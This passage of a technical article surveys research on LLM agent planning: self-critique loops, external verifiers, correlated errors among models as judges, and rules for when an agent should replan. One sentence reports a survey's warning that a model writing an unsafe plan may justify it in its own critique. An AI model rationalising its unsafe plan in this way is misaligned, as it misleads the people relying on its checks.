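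An expert helps write and check the rules once for each domain, and a user fills in missing details once for each problem. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately kept people out of the repeated prompting because it would take too much of people's time, and because someone who knows the answer can steer the model towards it without noticing.

For the airline, one hard critic could check the fare rules and another could check the seat count. A soft critic could assess whether a 5 a.m. departure suits someone travelling with small children. The model could also translate its plan into the format each critic reads.

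With VAL as the critic, this arrangement solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. It solved only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. Every plan VAL accepted was valid under the rules, but a verifier cannot accept a good plan that the model never generates. On a travel-planning benchmark, the critics raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate from 0.7% to about 4%.

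The guarantee also depends on whether someone has written the right rules. Kambhampati and colleagues used language models to help write the critics and to list which ones a travel plan needed. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a review of verification methods, describes the same weakness in one of the strictest systems, which uses the proof checker Lean to check each step of a model's reasoning. Lean guarantees that the proofs are valid, but the language model still writes the statements to be proved and decides which cases to cover. If a model left an exception out of its translation of the airline's fare policy, the hard critic would apply the faulty rule to every plan, so a person has to compare the translation with the policy.

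Liu, Zhao and colleagues have since built more specific feedback on top of VAL. When a plan fails, their program determines whether the missing condition is never met, is met too late, or is met and then undone by another step. In the block puzzle, step 7 fails for the first reason, because nothing in the plan puts block 1 on the table. A model trained for the purpose then edits that part of the plan and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. Across eight planning domains, the full system had the highest average success rate of the methods they compared.

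### A self-critique loop that helped

Bohnet and colleagues retested self-critique with models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro. For most tests, they put 16 solved problems in the planning prompt. They also ran the loop with VAL as an oracle. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows the gain from self-critique as a share of the gain from the oracle.

| Problem set | First plan | Self-critique | Oracle | Share of the oracle's gain |
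|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% | all of it |

In the first and last rows, the critic judged each plan five times, and the majority verdict counted. With one judgment per plan, the scores were 85.5% and 35.2%. Mini-Grid is a set of mazes with keys and locked rooms.

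The smaller gains have two different causes. In Mystery Blocksworld, even a perfect judge left more than 60% of the problems unsolved, so the planner was the limit and a better critic would have changed little. On the larger Blocksworld problems and the hard mazes, a perfect judge did clearly better than the critic, so the critic's mistakes reduced the number of problems solved. Bohnet and colleagues examined these mistakes on the larger Blocksworld problems and found that most were approvals of incorrect plans, and that the critic rarely rejected a correct one.

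Two other models improved by similar amounts on the smaller Blocksworld set. GPT-4o rose from 42.8% to 64.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, did not improve on Blocksworld.

### What the instructions contributed and what the calls bought

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one after another and tested each version on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. The first plan was right in 55% to 57% of cases in every version. In this table, each row from the fourth down also lacks everything missing from the rows above it.

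| Critic | Solved | Calls to the model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five votes, with worked examples of critiques | 84.6% | 14,000 |
| Two votes, with worked examples | 84.5% | 12,200 |
| One verdict, with worked examples | 79.7% | 6,300 |
| No worked examples | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| No written rules either | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| No numbered procedure either | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| No instruction to verify each action either | 57.5% | 3,400 |

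The critic in the bottom row was still told to evaluate the plan carefully and reason about it, but it raised the score by only 1.4 points over the first plan. Its prompt lacked the rules and the numbered procedure as well as the "verify each action" instruction, so the 57.5% does not measure the effect of that instruction alone. Removing the "verify each action" instruction lowered the score by 6.5 points, and removing the numbered procedure lowered it by 10.4.

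The procedure probably helped because it made the model write out the state after every action. At step 7 of the block puzzle, the critic could look up where block 1 was instead of working it out from the six earlier moves.

The weaker critics used fewer calls because they approved plans sooner. In the bottom row, the loop averaged 1.7 rounds per problem, compared with about three for the critic with full instructions. A drop in critique rounds therefore does not show that an agent's plans are getting better.

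The number of calls also gives a rough measure of the compute used. Without a critic, 1,000 problems take 1,000 calls. The loop with one verdict took 6,300 calls and raised the success rate from 56.2% to 79.7%, or about 23 extra calls for each of the 235 additional problems solved. Going from one verdict to five took another 7,700 calls and solved 49 more problems, at about 157 calls each.

The second figure is very uncertain because the gain is small. If the two runs were independent samples, it could be anywhere from about 95 calls to nearly 500. Two votes look slightly more efficient, at about 123 extra calls per extra problem. A tie counted as a rejection, so with two votes both had to approve the plan.

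The number of calls is also an imperfect measure of compute and time. A critique that writes out every state is much longer than a plan, and the planning prompt grows with each failed attempt. Extra votes use more compute but add little delay, because the model can produce them in parallel. In the worst case, a single problem takes 11 rounds of one plan and five votes each, or 66 calls.

Bohnet and colleagues did not compare their loop with plain resampling using the same number of calls. With 6,300 calls, they could have drawn about six plans per problem and picked the most common, or asked the model to choose the best. Voting on answers barely helped GPT-4 in Stechly and colleagues' test, so resampling might well have done worse than the loop, but nobody can tell from these results.

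The planning prompt told the model to provide only the plan, so the critique was its first chance to work through the problem in writing. Some of the gain may come from reasoning in writing, whether or not that reasoning is a critique. A fair test would also include a planner that can reason at about the length of the critique before writing its first plan.

Another useful test would keep the critic's verdicts but delete its explanations from the next prompt. If the score stayed the same, the critic would be helping only by determining when revision stops, and much shorter critiques might be enough.

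### Why the results differ

The best evidence on the disagreement comes from a side experiment in which Bohnet and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with prompts from the earlier studies. They varied how they stated the problem and whether they prompted the model to reason step by step:

| Problem stated in | Step-by-step reasoning | First plan | Self-critique | Gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | No | 18.5% | 19.2% | 0.7 points |
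| English | Yes | 20.3% | 29.7% | 9.4 points |
| PDDL | No | 40.3% | 47.3% | 7.0 points |
| PDDL | Yes | 39.2% | 65.0% | 25.8 points |

The gain ranged from almost nothing to nearly 26 points, even though every row used the same model. Reasoning and exact rules each helped, and using both helped most. Valmeekam and colleagues had given GPT-4 the rules of Blocksworld in English, with no example critiques and no set procedure for checking. Bohnet and colleagues instead wrote the rules in a form that the critic could apply line by line, and told it how to do so.

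The failure of Gemma 2 shows that the model also matters. But the studies do not show how much of the difference between GPT-4 and Gemini came from the model, because Bohnet and colleagues did not run the original GPT-4 with their full prompt.

Part of the gap between the two groups' results comes from their choice of tasks. Self-critique failed most clearly in graph colouring, which Bohnet and colleagues did not test. On Blocksworld, which both groups tested, it improved results by 15 points even in 2023.

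The two groups also judged success by different standards, so both can be right. Bohnet and colleagues asked whether self-critique improves on the first plan, while Valmeekam and colleagues mainly asked how it compares with a sound verifier. Where a team can state the rules as exactly as in Blocksworld, it can run a program like VAL, which is cheaper to run and more reliable than a model's critique. Self-critique would be most valuable where no such program exists, but there the critic often has no exact rules to apply.

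### When nobody has written down the rules

In the ablation, removing the critic's written rules but keeping its checking procedure lowered the success rate only from 79.5% to 74.4%. However, Gemini had very probably learned the rules of Blocksworld in training, since it is one of the best-known examples in planning. It could not have learned an airline's internal policy on fare exceptions in the same way.

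Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as both solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems covering many kinds of task. They measured a checker's usefulness by its "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. The invented airline critic accepted 72 of the 80 good bookings and 5 of the 20 bad ones, so its gain is 93.5% − 80% = 13.5 percentage points. This is the most that the solver's accuracy could rise if it kept trying until the checker accepted an answer.

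Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for questions of common sense, science or social science. A model can check a Sudoku grid just by applying the stated rules to its numbers. Checking a claim about chemistry takes much the same knowledge as answering the question, so a model that lacked the relevant fact when it answered will usually lack it when it checks.

Plans for airline bookings raise both kinds of question. If the prompt includes the airline's policy, a critic can apply it to check whether a basic economy ticket allows a change. To judge whether a layover is long enough, the critic needs information about the airport, and without it can only guess.

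Some results outside formal puzzles look much better. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which a model judged plans, which were then revised. The judge caught up to 90% of the errors, up to 100% of its objections were correct, and 96.5% of the plans settled within three rounds. These are the best figures across four models, and a settled plan can still be wrong. The survey also warns that a model that writes an unsafe plan may justify it in its own critique.

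### Critics that share the planner's mistakes

A check is most useful when the checker makes different mistakes from the solver. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by a model from another family. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more likely it was to accept a wrong answer.

Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking themselves, perhaps partly because some already do it while they work. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This measure is crude, since a model can write "let me check" without checking anything, but the finding is a reason to doubt that Bohnet and colleagues' gains would carry over to current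 reasoning models.

Where the work appears in the conversation also matters. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that when models rated their own code fixes in the same reply, they had a 0.89 chance of ranking a working fix above a broken one, compared with 0.99 in a fresh conversation. The separate critique prompt in Bohnet and colleagues' algorithm is therefore a sensible choice, and it takes no extra work to build.

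Using another company's model reduces shared mistakes but does not eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

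When wrong, models from the same company were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. So were more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. The airline would still have a problem in that case, because its critics would be likely to accept the same wrong plans.

Suppose a critic passes 25% of the bad bookings it sees. If a second critic has the same false-pass rate and errs independently, about 6% of bad bookings will get past both. If the second critic repeats 60% of the first one's false passes, 15% will get through. A team can measure this overlap by running both critics on a few hundred cases with known answers.

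Even different kinds of judge can share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised scoring models on work that people had also graded. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one of the specialised models made with high confidence, and allowing them more effort did not fix this. The human graders may have followed conventions that were missing from the instructions. Alternatively, the judges may have learned similar habits in training or read the instructions too literally. The data cannot separate these explanations. If unstated conventions are the cause, writing them down would help more than adding another judge.

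### How well current models plan without a critic

The early critics of self-critique were also reacting to how badly models planned, and models have since become better at planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since updated with newer models. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no tools and no critique layer, and VAL checked the plans. The researchers also ran every task with its names replaced by random strings, so that a model could not rely on the meaning of words such as "truck".

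| Planner | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planning program tested | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

These tasks are far harder than those in the earlier studies. The largest Blocksworld problem has 477 blocks, and models wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names, which may have helped it in four of the domains. It lost only seven tasks across the other four, where it never recognised the puzzle.

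The models did best on tasks whose plans repeat the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu. Gemini solved only 16 of 45 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu. The models used far more computing power than the classical programs, which often needed only seconds on a single processor core.

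On easier problems, adding a planning layer to a strong model may barely improve its results. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports tests on four sets of problems, including Mystery Blocksworld, from the older benchmark PlanBench. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% alone, and adding a system of agents that plan through PDDL changed its score by only 0.1 points. The same system raised GPT-5 mini from 76.6% to 91.6%. GPT-5.4 also did much better with it, reaching 100% on three of the sets and more than 90% on the fourth. A team therefore has to retest a planning layer whenever it changes the model.

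Even a good planner needs its plans checked on harder problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks, and VAL could identify every invalid plan with very little computation. The airline agent's five-step plan is much shorter than the plans most of those tasks require, and a current model should be able to order its steps easily. The plan is more likely to fail because of an outdated seat count or a fare rule missing from the prompt. The planning tests don't measure either risk, because they supply complete rules and include no outside changes.

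## Deciding when to replan

A plan that passes every check can still go out of date, as the airline agent's did when the connection sold out, so an agent also needs a rule for when to replan. Plan-and-Act replanned after every action, while AdaPlanner replanned when an assertion failed. An agent that waits too long follows an outdated plan, but replanning too often wastes time and money and may keep the agent switching plans.

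### What a new plan is worth

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat the choice as a comparison of benefit and cost. At each step t, the model reads the context cₜ, which contains the latest observation and the recent history. It also has the plan from the previous step, pₜ₋₁. In a single reply, it then does three things:

1. It decides whether to plan. The decision dₜ is 1 for a new plan and 0 for keeping the old one.
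2. If dₜ is 1, it writes a new plan, pₜ. Otherwise pₜ is the same as pₜ₋₁.
3. It chooses an action, aₜ, based on the context and the current plan.

No separate module makes the decision. The model chooses to plan simply by starting its reply with a marker that opens a plan.

The benefit of replanning is the planning advantage:

A_plan(cₜ) = E[V(cₜ, pₜ) − V(cₜ, pₜ₋₁)]

V is the total future reward the agent can expect if it acts under a given plan. E is the average over all the plans the model might write, since the same model can write a good plan on one occasion and a poor one on the next. The cost has three parts:

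C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The agent should replan when A_plan is greater than C_plan. Only one of these quantities is easy to measure:

| Term | Meaning | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| A_plan | Expected gain from the new plan | Nobody computes it; the model learns from the task's rewards |
| C_tokens = k_tokens × plan length | A price per token, k_tokens, times the number of tokens in the plan | The researchers measure it and can charge the model for it |
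| C_latency | The cost of the time spent planning | About zero, because the games wait for the agent |
| C_noise = k_noise × f_p × (1 − Q̄_p) | The harm from erratic replanning; f_p is how often the agent plans, Q̄_p is the average quality of its plans, and k_noise sets the scale | Conceptual only; backtracking serves as a rough sign of it |

The instability term, C_noise, is hard to apply to a single decision because f_p and Q̄_p describe a whole run. It may also count the same harm twice, because if V is the reward the agent will actually get, V already includes whatever the agent loses by changing its plan. The framework is best read as a list of factors to weigh, since nobody could use it to calculate whether to replan at step 4 of a booking.

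### A break-even example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an old plan loses 0.01 of value at each step, compared with a fresh one. Replanning reduces value by 0.02 through token use and 0.03 through instability, and the delay has no effect. After n steps, the planning advantage is 0.01n and the total reduction is 0.05. Replanning is worthwhile only if 0.01n > 0.05, which is when the plan is more than five steps old.

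Small changes in the assumptions shift this point considerably. If half of the new plans turn out no better than the old one, the average advantage halves and the agent should wait for more than ten steps. If delay adds 0.04 to the cost, it should wait for more than nine.

Paglieri and colleagues call a plan's loss of value "plan drift". They expect plans to drift faster when they are detailed, when the planner is inaccurate, and when the environment is changeable. Drift can also be sudden. When the connection sells out, the airline agent's plan might lose 0.40 in one step, and the agent should then replan at once, however new the plan is. Replanning at fixed intervals suits gradual drift, but a rebooking plan may keep nearly all its value until it suddenly becomes useless.

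### How often an untrained model should plan

The researchers tested planning frequency in two games. Crafter is a survival game similar to Minecraft, in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures, with 22 achievements to unlock. In Partially-Observable Graph Search (POGS), the agent must find a target in a network but can see only the part near its own position. The researchers prompted Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, never to plan, to plan at every step, or to plan at fixed intervals such as every two, four or eight steps. The model played each game with 100 random seeds at each setting.

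Intermediate frequencies did best in both games. In Crafter, planning every four steps scored 0.379, compared with 0.343 for never planning and 0.349 for planning at every step. These differences are small, with less than one achievement between the best and worst settings if the score is the share of achievements unlocked. Picking the best of several settings with noisy scores also tends to exaggerate its lead. Planning every four steps used about 21 times as many tokens as never planning.

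In POGS, the agent that planned at every step backtracked the most, returning to where it had been two steps earlier, and it reached the target less often than agents that planned less. This backtracking may help explain why constant planning hurts, though agents that never planned also backtracked a lot. The researchers suggest that longer prompts may have distracted the model too, although their program deleted the old plan whenever the model wrote a new one.

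An intermediate planning frequency is not always best. In POGS, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with no planning, or with only about one plan at the start, than with more frequent planning. In Crafter, Llama-3.1-8B got sharply worse the more it planned. Gemini also did badly in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the plan markers with markers from its own reasoning training. The "every four steps" result comes from one model in one game, so a team would have to repeat the test on its own tasks.

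Paglieri and colleagues tried the obvious alternative of telling models to plan only when necessary, but the models usually planned either always or never. They considered the results too unreliable to include as a baseline, so there is no score to compare. The failure is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that separate executors almost never recognised a blocked subgoal without help.

### Training a model to choose

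Since prompting failed, the researchers trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. In the first, the 70B model played 1,024 games of Crafter, and the 8B model learned to imitate its plans and actions. A comparison model learned from the same actions with the plans deleted. In the second stage, the models played the game themselves, and reinforcement learning strengthened the choices that earned more reward. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without the first stage.

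| Model and training | Planning | Score | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 70B, untrained | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, untrained | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, untrained | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, imitation only | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, imitation only | Model decides | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Model decides | 0.210 | 10,819 |
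| 8B, both stages | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, both stages | Model decides | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Without the examples, reinforcement learning produced an agent that planned a great deal and played worse than one that never planned. When training began with imitation of the examples, agents that planned scored almost 9 points higher out of 100 after reinforcement learning than agents that didn't. The gap was already almost 6 points after imitation alone.

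The examples could not have taught the model when to plan, because the teacher planned at a fixed interval in each game, which the researchers picked at random from 2 to 12 steps. Any skill in deciding when to plan must have come mostly from reinforcement learning, during which the average gap between plans rose from about 13 steps to 23.

Some evidence suggests that the choices also got better. In ratings by GPT-5 mini, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16%, and 41% of its replans were justified, up from 35%. These figures may overlap, because the rating instructions also counted a replan as justified if the agent had finished the previous plan. Depending on the overlap, 39% to 59% of the plans were neither completed nor replaced for a good reason, so the agent's timing was still poor even though it had learned to plan less often.

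The trained 8B model scored 0.387 with 85% fewer tokens than the untrained 70B model's best setting, which scored 0.379. Only the 8B model had been trained on Crafter, so a 70B model with the same training would be a fairer comparison. The untrained 70B model also scored 0.343 without planning, using a third of the trained 8B model's tokens.

Training was also sensitive to penalties and settings. The agent maximises the sum of γᵗ × (R_task − dₜ × C_tokens) over all steps, where R_task is the task's reward and γ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. When Paglieri and colleagues also penalised frequent planning, long replies and invalid actions in early runs, agents often stopped planning entirely, so the researchers removed those penalties. In a later test, a penalty of 0.001 or 0.005 per token reduced planning without much effect on the score. The researchers think a practised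 agent plans as part of choosing its actions. When another setting let training move the model too far from its starting point, the agent planned only once, at the start of the game.

All of this evidence comes from small, older models, and the trained agents played only Crafter. No trained agent finished the game on its own, though the best one did when people wrote its plans.

### Longer plans outside games

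*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies when to replan in tasks involving mathematics, science, financial tables and web research. At each turn, the model decides whether to make a new plan, continue the old one or act directly. A plan describes the current situation, the proposed actions and the state the model expects after each action. These predictions are useful for replanning because the agent can compare them with what happens.

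To make training examples, the researchers had a language model read another model's successful reasoning, label the turns that needed a plan, and write the plans. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on these examples and then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which made plans 22.8% longer on average but raised the share of turns with a plan by only 2.0 percentage points. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model learned to plan further ahead rather than more often.

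This agent looks quite different from Paglieri's in the underlying figures. It already planned on 84.4% of turns before reinforcement learning, and on 86.4% afterwards. Most of the plans covered a single step, though the share of turns with a longer plan rose from 5.3% to 14.9%. Writing a one-step plan on most turns makes it closer to ReAct than to the Crafter agent that kept a plan for 23 steps. The two results therefore neither conflict with nor confirm each other.

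The researchers also tried removing the option to skip planning from the training examples. Average token use rose 11%, from 4,925 to 5,451, and accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.2%, a difference of about 14 answers in 990. Training on the original reasoning, with no added plans or decisions, gave 65.3% accuracy with only 3,844 tokens. So before reinforcement learning, the added plans and decisions raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points but used 28% more tokens.

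The self-regulating version looked better during reinforcement learning. In a separate test with an 8B model, it reached 56.2% after 400 training steps, while the ordinary version reached 47.6% and used more tokens. The ordinary version had peaked at step 200, then increasingly ran out of context. But the self-regulating model had also started from worked examples, and in a comparison where both kinds of model learned from examples, the self-regulating structure added only 1.2 to 3.5 points. Deng and colleagues did not check whether the individual decisions to plan or skip planning were right.

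### Judging when old reasoning is enough

Nobody in these experiments measured the planning advantage of a single decision. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, found a cheap substitute that works on runs the agent has already finished. They studied the reasoning an agent writes before an action, which may or may not contain a plan. Their procedure goes through a successful run turn by turn:

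1. It deletes the reasoning at one turn and leaves the actions and results as they were.
2. It measures how much less likely the model now is to choose the same action at that turn and at every later one.
3. If none of those probabilities falls by more than a set limit, the deletion stands. Otherwise the program restores the reasoning.

The remaining reasoning seems to be what the agent needed. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on these shortened runs, then used the same signal during reinforcement learning. Compared with ordinary training, this cut the agent's reasoning tokens by 32% to 80% on four sets of tasks and kept its success rate within 1.4 points.

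How often the agent skipped reasoning depended heavily on the task. It acted without new reasoning on 70% of turns in simulated science experiments, 56% in online shopping and 52% in phone-style apps, but on only 6% when searching for answers to questions. Each search result may change what to look for next, so earlier reasoning goes out of date quickly. This variation is a good reason not to copy a planning frequency from one kind of work to another.

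This method uses only successful runs to select which reasoning to delete. It can identify reasoning that changed nothing, but it can't show where an agent should have stopped to reconsider in a run that failed because it didn't. Failing to reconsider costs the airline more than unnecessary reasoning does.

In a broader version of the idea, an agent decides which piece of work to do next, and replanning is one of the options. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports that such an agent beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. This is better evidence about strong models than the Crafter results. However, the agent also used more of its budget than the directly controlled agent did, so part of its lead may come from doing more work within the same limit.

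### A separate switch between reacting and planning

Paglieri, Deng and Cheng all trained the agent itself to make the choice. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) instead trained a small separate policy to choose between a fast neural network that reacts to the current situation and a slower search program that plans ahead. Neither the network nor the search program is a language model. The network had learned to imitate the search program on half of the tasks and was unreliable on the rest.

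They measure both planning and acting in time. Each action takes 1 unit, and making a plan of k steps takes αk units. With their usual α of 0.5, a ten-step plan takes 5 units to make and 10 to carry out, so planning is worthwhile if the fast network would need more than 15 steps to get equally far. This gives the delay term a definite value, but the researchers set it themselves and did not time a real planner.

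The switch receives an uncertainty score from the fast network, the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, and a short history of all three. To get the score, the researchers ran four copies of the network and measured how much the copies disagreed or how evenly their predictions were spread across the possible actions. They withheld the full state of the world from the switch because it might make errors in unfamiliar situations, just as the fast network does.

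The switch beat every fixed strategy in all five tasks. In box pushing, it took an average of 24.3 units, compared with 44.7 for the best fixed strategy, and with a robot arm it took 12.2, compared with 30.0. In the other three tasks, it took 4% to 21% less. Without the uncertainty score, the average over all tasks rose from 24.1 units to 36.8. Without the history, it rose to 43.5, which suggests that detecting a lack of progress matters at least as much as measuring uncertainty.

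When Labiosa and Hanna increased the penalty for planning, the switch triggered planning less often but kept about the same mix of short and long plans. Deng's training lengthened plans but hardly changed how often planning occurred. The difference is understandable, since Deng rewarded correct answers rather than varying a penalty for planning. When random disturbances affected the actions, Labiosa and Hanna's switch used far fewer long plans. It also stopped planning altogether after further training made the fast network reliable.

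The planner had a perfect model of the world, and the world didn't change while it planned. More importantly for the airline example, the agent carried out each plan to the end without reconsidering. The switch controls when planning starts but can't stop a plan partway through, so an agent using it would have gone on to cancel the reservation.

### Replanning on surprise or failure

An agent can also wait to replan until it sees evidence against its plan. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula et al., 2026) tested this approach in a cooking game where a language model works with an unfamiliar partner. A small statistical program uses the partner's moves to estimate which job the partner is doing, such as chopping or washing up. If the partner's next move is very unlikely under that estimate, the program interrupts the agent and triggers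 replanning.

One odd move may mean nothing, so the program also requires that the estimate has been stable and confident, that the agent is in the middle of a job, and that some time has passed since the last replan. The researchers compared this trigger with three others: replanning every ten steps, replanning whenever the partner finished a job or picked up a relevant item, and asking a language model whether to replan. The table gives the average reward for four of the nine settings, with the number of replans per game in brackets.

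| Kitchen and partner's speciality | Surprise | Every ten steps | Partner event | Model as judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 (2.0) | 1,490 (43.0) | 1,510 (169.0) | 1,480 (119.0) |
| Open, chopping and cooking | 337 (1.8) | 515 (15.0) | 304 (50.4) | 403 (34.0) |
| Ring, plating and washing | 663 (1.6) | 695 (66.9) | 629 (107.1) | 721 (97.1) |
| Ring, fetching ingredients | 506 (9.3) | 416 (52.8) | 455 (110.9) | 558 (103.3) |

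Replanning on surprise usually earned a similar reward with far fewer replans. It was not reliably better, and in the second row it did much worse than a simple timer. Rewards varied so much between games that most of the smaller differences mean little. In a third kitchen, where the two players depended on each other more closely, the agent earned almost no reward with any trigger. Goel and colleagues attribute much of this to the planner, GPT-4o.

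Agents that knew about a change did not always adapt to it. In the open kitchen, the agent with the surprise trigger and an older agent without it guessed the partner's job about equally well, at 79% and 78%. But when its guess was right, the older agent still chose or continued an unsuitable job in 41% of decisions, compared with 20% for the agent with the trigger. The agents in Singh and colleagues' tests also often saw evidence of a change and carried on regardless. In the first setting in the table, putting the estimate only in the prompt gave a reward of 1,190, while using it only to interrupt the agent gave 1,405. Forcing the agent to make a new decision seems to help more than adding information to its prompt.

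The simplest surprise that can prompt an agent to replan is a failed tool call. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that planned one tool call at a time with agents that planned all their calls at the start and replanned only after a failure. The tasks were questions that required several lookups in databases or Wikipedia. Accuracy was similar in most cases, and planning everything at the start typically used a third to half as many tokens. On one set of database questions, GPT-5-mini answered 90.1% correctly with full plans and 91.2% when planning step by step, but step-by-step planning used almost five times as many input tokens.

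There were exceptions in both directions. On the Wikipedia questions, Qwen3-235B scored almost 10 points higher step by step. On another database set, Gemini 3 Flash scored 17 points higher with full plans. The step-by-step version repeated an identical call in 36% of those questions, and the full-plan version never did. Otani and colleagues suggest that rewriting the whole remaining plan pushes an agent to try something different, while an agent that chooses only the next call tends to retry the one that failed.

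These databases did not change during a task, and a failed lookup did no harm. For the airline agent, the first call to fail would be the booking, which comes after the cancellation. Replanning on failure is a good default when an agent only reads information, but it is unsafe when the step before the failure cannot be undone.

### When the world does not wait

The game studies did not account for delay because the games paused for the agent. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) measured delay in simulated robots, drones and traffic. Replanning got slower as the record of past events grew, and with eight agents sharing a task, one new plan took almost 30 seconds. In three of the simulations, a system with no limits completed every task but missed its deadline on 85% to 100% of replanning calls, which its success rate alone would not have shown.

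The controller allows a replan only if a trigger has fired, at least δ steps have passed since the last call to the planner, and at least ω steps since the plan last changed. The first waiting period prevents repeated calls, and the second gives a new plan time to work. Repeated failures can override both. The system also shortens the prompt before each planner call.

In a small test with a real robot arm, the controller raised success at picking up fruit from 24% to 40% and cut the average number of replans per attempt from 3.4 to 1.9. An arm that planned only once succeeded 8% of the time. The waiting periods don't explain all of the improvement, because the shorter prompts also made each plan faster. In one easy navigation test, robots succeeded 53.3% of the time whether they never replanned or replanned four or five times.

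### Choosing a rule

Replanning at a fixed interval is the easiest rule to build and a good baseline. A team can run the same tasks while planning only at the start, every eight steps, every four steps, and every step, then compare success, tokens and delay. This needs no training and takes an afternoon to set up. If a single plan does as well as the others, as it did in Liu's navigation test, the team can keep the single plan. Fixed intervals work poorly when plans fail suddenly, because a plan may fail just after the agent has replanned, and the agent will then follow it until the next interval.

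For the airline, it makes more sense to replan when something unexpected happens. The preconditions in the PDDL version of step 4 can serve as the trigger, provided that the program fetches the seat count immediately before the cancellation. This takes one query, and the agent writes a new plan only if the seats are gone. A waiting period is sensible for weak signals, such as a slow reply or a small price change, but it should never delay the response to a failed precondition.

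A learned decision requires much more: a model the team can train, a simulator in which it can fail thousands of times, and a reward that reflects what the airline cares about. Paglieri's training covered a single game, and most runs took one to two days on eight high-end graphics processors. Such training may be worthwhile for an agent that does the same kind of work millions of times and wastes much of its budget on needless planning. A team that uses a commercial model it can't retrain could train a small switch like Labiosa and Hanna's, if it can find a signal that predicts when the model is about to make a mistake. Even then, the seat check before step 4 belongs in the program, so that no model can skip it.

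## Deciding whether a critic may interrupt a run

The seat check before step 4 works because a program can test one stated condition. Many runs go wrong in ways that nobody wrote a condition for, as when an agent spends ten steps searching flights from the wrong airport. To catch these failures, a developer can have a second model estimate after each step how likely the run is to fail, and interrupt the agent when the estimate is high. This critic interrupts work in progress, unlike a check on a plan before the agent acts, so it can also derail a run that would have succeeded.

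### An accurate critic that lowered success

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic with 0.6 billion parameters on 7,636 steps from agents' runs. Each step's label recorded whether the whole run succeeded. On tasks it had not been trained on, the critic's AUROC was 0.94. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a critic gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

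The researchers then let the critic interrupt three agents, up to three times per run, whenever it estimated the chance of failure at above 60%. One version of the program undid the agent's last action and had it try again, while the other left the action in place and warned the agent that it might lead to failure. They ran both versions with the critic's raw scores and with scores adjusted for overconfidence.

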